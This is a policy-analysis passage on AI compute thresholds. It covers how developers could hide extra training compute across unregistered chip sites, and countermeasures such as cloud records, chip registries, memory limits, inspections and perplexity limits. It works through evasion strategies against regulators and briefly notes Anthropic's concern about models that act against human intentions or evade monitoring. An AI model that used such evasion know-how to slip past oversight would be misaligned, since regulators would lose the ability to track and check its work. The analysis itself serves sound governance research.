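Rahman notes that finding one site of a hidden run can expose the others, but that newer training methods can continue after losing a site, so inspectors should visit all the suspected sites at the same time. When unregistered chips only top up a registered run, the regulator may need to find just the one extra site to prove its case. It would still need training records to show how much computation those chips contributed, since owning A100s doesn't prove that the developer used them in the run.

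### What cloud companies could share

A developer that rents the extra chips leaves a customer record with the cloud company. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes using such records to find developers who split a large run into smaller jobs. Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten cloud companies to be able to host the largest runs. These companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. They could also check customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body under coded names.

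The proposed system flags any job that exceeds a limit on total operations, speed or network bandwidth. It then adds up each customer's flagged jobs, including jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs from 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold. A hundredth of the European threshold is 10^23 FLOP. Over 70 days, 650 rented A100s would perform about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a system using that limit would flag them.

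This is a strong argument for using cloud records, because using them needs no new chips and could start soon. Seferis and Fist also argue that disguising a job can only add activity, because the training must still perform the same operations. They accept that their method would fail if separate jobs could train together while exchanging almost no data.

Kryś and colleagues are more doubtful and expect split runs to be hard to detect unless cloud companies share information. They wrote in 2025 that work on identity checks and job monitoring was too slow. Ansari adds that cloud records do not cover chips a developer owns, and that nobody combines the records of different companies.

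The assumption of fewer than ten companies is also weaker for a top-up. Few companies can host one of the largest runs, but many, including small ones that might not take part, can rent out 650 old A100s. The evidence that Seferis and Fist used on low-communication training came from tests with about 32 chips, and Covenant-72B has since exceeded that scale.

If the developer owns its H100s and rents the A100s, the cloud company sees only the smaller job running on the A100s. Seferis and Fist suggest treating any training job that exchanges data with the outside as suspicious, but large companies now train across several data centres for ordinary reasons. The regulator would have to match the rental with the developer's registered chips. Sharing the data could also reveal customers' plans to cloud companies that compete with them. Sending reports only to the regulator would reduce this risk.

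Cloud records are therefore worth collecting for rented chips, but they are no substitute for searching a developer's own buildings.

### Combining the measures

Rahman rated six countermeasures by how well they would work if governments adopted them. The last column shows how much Rahman thinks each would burden people who are not training models across many sites.

| Measure | Against private actors | Against states | Burden on others |
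|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | high | low | extreme |
| Internet traffic monitoring | very low | very low | medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | medium | medium | low |
| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low |

Rahman recommends all but the first two. These ratings are expert judgements about runs spread over many small sites. For a top-up, the rating for whistleblowing is probably too high unless the engineers at the registered site know about the extra chips. Inspections may deserve a higher rating against private developers, because the regulator already knows the registered site's address. Every recommended measure except inspections and the memory limit is harder to use against states, because a government can protect its own projects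 from investigators and punish whistleblowers.

Baker and colleagues explain how several imperfect measures can support one another. They describe six layers of verification. Three use equipment:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that sample the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use

The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. When complete, each layer should be able to detect violations on its own. The layers also strengthen one another, because someone who wants to tamper with a sensor may need help from a technician who could report it.

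Each layer must check that declared work is described truthfully and obeys the rules, that known chips do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden clusters. An evader needs to defeat only one of these checks and will probably choose the weakest, which for a top-up is the search for hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues designed their system for uses of thousands of chips over several months, so 650 A100s could fall below its scale. They recognise that small violations can add up to a large one, and suggest that each check could look for violations half as large as the rules allow overall.

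Equipment at the registered site cannot measure a chip in another building, but it might detect that chip's work. A device that samples network data could record model updates arriving from outside, and replay could show that no registered chip had produced them. This is also an inference. The devices would have to work on samples because a server connection can carry a terabyte of data in about ten seconds. The equipment layers need years of development before a government could trust them against a determined opponent, while interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation.

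Much of the evidence will be ambiguous, such as a 5 percent shortfall in chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, first asking for an explanation and then moving on to a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary halt or a partial penalty. The European Commission already has the power to ask for an explanation.

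## Writing thresholds that are harder to slip past

Part of the gap comes from the wording of the rules rather than from weak detection. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues lets small clusters stay unregistered, and neither the EU nor California requires a full list of the chips used in a run. Lawmakers could change these rules without waiting for new technology, though each change would also burden people who aren't trying to evade them.

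### A memory limit for unregistered clusters

A cluster threshold that counts only speed allows older chips more total memory than newer ones. Fifty 80-gigabyte A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of accelerator memory, over three times as much, and can hold a much larger model. Rahman describes the treaty's limit as one on speed alone and recommends that it also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s.

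The table shows how much different limits would spread out the 650 A100s in the worked example if every cluster were kept small enough to stay unregistered. The figures are based on 16 bytes of memory per parameter, the ratio in Rahman's simulated A100 sites.

| Limit on an unregistered cluster | A100s per site | Largest model per site | Sites for 650 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents, speed only | 50 | 250 billion parameters | 13 |
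| 8 H100-equivalents, speed only | 25 | 125 billion | 26 |
| 1,280 gigabytes | 16 | 80 billion | 41 |
| 640 gigabytes | 8 | 40 billion | 82 |

For these chips, the memory limit is stricter than halving the speed limit would be.

Rahman estimates its effect on runs hidden entirely in small clusters. The largest model that one site could hold would fall from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion, and a developer would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model. The hardware needed to reach 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50 percent more, rising from $31 million to about $46 million, which would hardly stop a wealthy company. The extra sites are the stronger deterrent, because each one needs equipment and staff that could reveal the run.

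The limit would also affect some top-ups. At 16 bytes per parameter, a DiLoCo learner for a dense model with 100 billion parameters needs about 1,600 gigabytes, which would fit on fifty A100s but not in a cluster within the memory limit. The 535-billion-parameter Marin model would need more than 8,000 gigabytes, too much for an unregistered cluster under either limit. Several small sites could still share one copy of a model, with some loss of efficiency.

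Rahman expects the burden on others to be minimal, because workstations with four to eight chips, standard 640-gigabyte servers and rendering farms all fall well below the limit. But Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can have 192 gigabytes each and are more than twice as fast as the H100, so a single server with eight of them exceeds both limits. Every participant in Covenant-72B had at least one such server and would have had to register, as would a university department that bought one.

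The paper gives two different memory limits. It recommends 1,280 gigabytes, but its passage on the burden requires owners to register at 4,000 gigabytes or more, "usually 17 or more specialized AI chips". Seventeen H100s have 1,360 gigabytes, just above the lower limit, so 4,000 is probably a mistake. A legislator who copied the higher figure would let owners keep 49 A100s unregistered, almost as many as with no memory limit.

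### Smaller clusters

If a memory limit proves too weak, governments could lower the size at which a cluster must be registered. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests trying the memory limit first, because monitoring smaller clusters makes tracking harder and more intrusive.

Lowering the treaty's limit could quickly increase the number of owners involved. Owners other than the five largest technology firms had about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a tenth of that capacity is in clusters of between 8 and 16 H100-equivalents, halving the limit from 16 to 8 would add between 37,000 and 75,000 clusters to the register.

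A lower limit reduces the number of chips that people can lawfully leave unregistered. It does not affect a developer who keeps 650 A100s in one building and ignores the rule, since that cluster already exceeds the treaty's limit many times over. The EU and California have no cluster threshold to lower, so they would have to create a register to adopt this measure.

### Investigating below the legal line

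A safety margin needs no register of small clusters, but it has to grow with the unregistered capacity a developer could add unnoticed, and a wider margin produces more false alarms. Suppose 100 runs a year finish between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many fall between 1 and 2 × 10^24 as between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25. A regulator with a margin of 5 percent below the European threshold of 10^25 would investigate about 2 of them. With a margin of 20 percent it would investigate about 10, and with 50 percent about 30. If one of those 30 runs had secretly crossed the threshold, the other 29 investigations would be false alarms.

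The burden on developers depends on what the regulator asks for. A developer could quickly answer a letter requesting the number of parameters and training tokens, while an inspection could disrupt its work and expose trade secrets. It makes sense to start with the letter and save inspections for developers whose answers look wrong. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to help by tracking customers' chip-hours and issuing warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at their data or code.

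In Europe, a 5 percent margin would be too small even if every chip were registered. The Commission accepts a 30 percent error in honest estimates, and covering that error alone requires a 23 percent margin.

Ansari also reports a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would make small top-ups less of a problem. But the rule would no longer automatically cover models between the current and proposed thresholds, though the Commission could still designate them individually.

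### Counting all chips under common control

American banks face a similar problem. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers make several smaller deposits to avoid the report, which is called structuring. The law requires a bank to add together transactions that it knows are by or for the same person on the same day. Splitting a sum to avoid the report is a crime, even if the money was honestly earned. Rahman uses the comparison to argue that a regulator could audit organisations it suspects of undisclosed purchases of computing equipment.

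The AI equivalent of adding up deposits would be to count all the chips a developer controls, wherever they are. Executive Order 14110, however, counted only machines in a single data centre with fast connections, so a company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites would have stayed below the threshold of about 101,000. SB 53 already applies the idea to money, since its $500 million revenue test includes the revenues of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner.

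"Control" would have to mean deciding what the chips compute. If it meant ownership, Microsoft would be responsible for its customers' training runs, and a developer that rented all its chips would have none to count. The counting period also has to be longer than the single day that banks use. It should cover the whole run, including any chips used for only part of it.

The rule would apply to a second building or a subsidiary, and most of the burden would fall on large companies, which know what they own. It would be harder to apply to a community project such as Covenant-72B, which at least 70 participants trained on chips that no single owner controlled. Kryś and colleagues warn that in a fully decentralised network there may be no obvious person to hold responsible. A law could count all chips that people knowingly use to train the same model, but it would still have to specify who files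 the report.

Bank regulators can also rely on a third party, the bank, which sees each deposit and has little reason to hide it. Cloud companies are in a similar position with rented chips, but there is no such third party when a developer owns the hardware.

American tax investigators enforcing the law against structuring seized money from small businesses that had made many deposits just under $10,000. A Treasury inspector found in 2017 that most of the businesses in the sampled cases had earned the money legally, and Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. A ban on splitting training runs could also penalise companies that divide training among several sites for ordinary reasons, such as limited electricity, so the offence should require proof that the developer meant to avoid the threshold.

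### Declaring every chip used in a run

Registering existing chips covers hardware whether or not it is used for training. Lawmakers could also, or instead, require a declaration for each large run that lists the type, number, owner, location and dates of use of every group of chips involved. Developers who estimate their compute from hardware already need most of this information for the European Commission's formula.

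The duty has to begin well below the threshold, because a developer hiding a crossing will claim that its run stayed under the threshold. If the duty began at 10^24 FLOP in Europe, it would cover runs that 1,000 H100s can finish in about 23 days. Well-funded companies could easily comply. The duty would also cover open projects such as Marin, which already publish most of the facts but have fewer people to fill in forms.

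The main benefit, as with a duty to register, is that the offence is easier to prove. One undeclared rack taking part in a run would be enough for investigators to act, but they would still have to find it.

The penalty must also be large enough to deter evasion. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to Rahman, while renting the 650 A100s in the worked example would cost about $1.4 million. A company willing to pay for the chips might be willing to risk the fine. The EU's fines are a much better deterrent. They rise with a company's turnover, and they also apply to providers of general-purpose models that give incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request.

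### Company size, spending and tested abilities

All these rules still depend on a count of chips or operations. If the law applied to every model from a company above a certain size, using unregistered chips would not change a large company's duties. Revenue is easy to audit, but it is a poor guide to risk. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors may have almost no revenue, while a large retailer might train only small models. California avoids burdening the retailer by covering only companies with both high revenue and a frontier model, but identifying a frontier model again depends on a compute count.

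A threshold based on spending is closer to what matters. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that the cost condition would have gradually raised the threshold as computing became cheaper. The bill calculated cost at market prices, so a developer could not have avoided the threshold by using chips it had already paid for. But it calculated that cost from the compute used, so leaving out 650 A100s would lower both figures. A company's total annual spending on AI research would be harder to understate, because auditors check it for other reasons.

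Rules based on tested abilities would avoid the problem, because a model's abilities don't depend on whether the chips that trained it were registered. Barnett supports mandatory reporting of capabilities but doubts that regulators can yet use them to set clear limits. Research on how AI might cause catastrophes is at an early stage, benchmarks often miss important abilities, and scores are difficult to translate into levels of risk. Tests also can't be run until at least part of the training is done. Testing every model would be expensive, so regulators would need a way to choose which to test first, and the amount of computation used in training is still the obvious basis for that choice.

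### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure based on the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity comes from a simpler quantity called pretraining loss, which researchers measure after a model has learned from text but before reinforcement learning:

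loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage saying that Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit until their methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a specific milestone.

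OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say in their post where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the limit. The idea is a proposal for cooperation among companies and is still far from becoming law.

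Perplexity is an appealing measure against top-ups because a regulator could calculate it from the raw model and some text that the developer had not trained on, without knowing how many chips existed. Loss also falls gradually during training, so a developer could stop at the limit, which is harder to do with a test of finished abilities. But customers do not use the raw model, and the regulator would have to be sure that it had received the right one.

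Comparing perplexity between companies' models also requires care. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-character text into 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.9 per token, and another splits it into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.6. Both have a total loss of 180, so they predict the text equally well, but their perplexities are 2.5 and 1.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this particular problem.

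Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets out these drawbacks.

Kaplan first objects that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argues that developers could change their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries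 a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions. Anthropic would also track finished models' abilities, their capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

The objection that a developer could deliberately worsen its model's loss is serious for a regulator. Most precautions against cheating on AI tests are designed to catch developers who want a high score, such as those who train on the questions, but here the developer would want a bad score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a highly capable model that would score badly because it never uses the letter Z. They still think a limit would do some good alongside other measures.

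Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among publicly released reasoning models, abilities at a fixed perplexity still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same is true of the leading companies, but if it is, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

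Total training compute does better on this point, because the European count includes reinforcement learning. But it misses gains in efficiency. If a developer learns to train a better model with the same number of operations, perplexity falls but compute stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an AI evaluation group, who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason. Each measure covers a weakness of the other, so a regulator would learn more by asking for both.

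### Can compute thresholds last?

Some critics think better drafting cannot fix compute thresholds. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, argued soon after the veto of SB 1047 that a fixed threshold covers more small companies as computing gets cheaper, so lawmakers have to keep raising it. But developers also learn to build equally capable models with less compute. Eighteen months after GPT-4 appeared with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important tests. If lawmakers raise the threshold, models with abilities that once worried them will fall below it.

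Ball added that SB 1047 would probably not have covered OpenAI's o1 models, which improve when they have more time to reason, even though the bill was meant for the next generation of models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raises a similar concern about laws that assume abilities come mainly from larger pretraining runs.

Ball thinks training across several sites makes the difficulty worse, because a developer can keep each site below the level at which anyone has to ask questions. Nearly everyone in AI would benefit from better methods for multi-site training, including large companies short of electricity, universities that share a few hundred chips, and Chinese developers under export controls. Ball therefore expected progress, though it was unclear in 2024 whether training could combine different companies' data centres or different types of chip. Covenant-72B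 and Decoupled DiLoCo have since shown, at modest scale, that both are possible.

Ball also fears that strict rules would work like the war on drugs and drive development out of sight. Ball thinks governments should assume they do not control AI and build institutions that can cope with it, but still accepts compute thresholds as a rough, temporary way to identify the largest companies.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, has a more basic objection. He argues that what people call AI is ordinary computing, made up of chips, networks, data and software that also do many other jobs. Controlling AI through these components would therefore mean controlling computing in general, which he considers neither practical nor desirable.

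This objection is weak against a rule for clusters of 100,000 H100s, which are built for AI and which only a few organisations own. It becomes stronger as the limit falls. A treaty that covered a single modern server would affect many ordinary users, and one that covered gaming chips would affect millions.

Kryś and colleagues answer part of the sceptics' case. Training with less communication changes where the chips can be, but it does not reduce the operations needed, so developers with the most chips keep their advantage. Large companies can also adopt any method that a community project invents. The most advanced chips are too expensive for most people, and fast memory accounts for nearly half their cost. For these reasons, Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful. They show that compute still matters, but not that regulators can count it, and they think split runs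 have become much more feasible.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, accepts more of the criticism. Barnett argues that a threshold works only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are safe. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, the compute needed for an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fall to 10^24 FLOP in seven months to just over two years. A cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to stay unregistered under the treaty, can perform 10^24 operations in a two-year run.

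Small top-ups hardly matter by comparison. Even at the slowest of those rates, a 5 percent top-up helps a developer about as much as waiting 17 days for better algorithms. Doubling the capacity helps about as much as waiting seven and a half months.

Barnett concludes that compute rules would probably become unworkable if methods kept improving, for instance once a single gaming chip could train a dangerous model. The proposed treaty would therefore also restrict research, which would be much more controversial than a chip register. Nobody knows when it would be too late to act, so Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips early. Someone who doubts that a treaty will ever be necessary has less reason to accept the burden of early tracking.

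Ball's dilemma about raising or lowering thresholds is real, but how serious it is depends on the threshold's purpose. The AI Act places duties on the developers of the most advanced models, and the Commission can raise its threshold as those models grow, which makes old chips less important. A treaty meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach would have to lower its threshold as algorithms improve, so old chips would become more important. In 70 days, the 650 A100s in the worked example can supply about 4 percent of 10^25 FLOP or 43 percent of 10^24, and they would reach 10^23 on their own in 16 days. A treaty would therefore need a far more complete register than the AI Act does, and would need it before the threshold was lowered.
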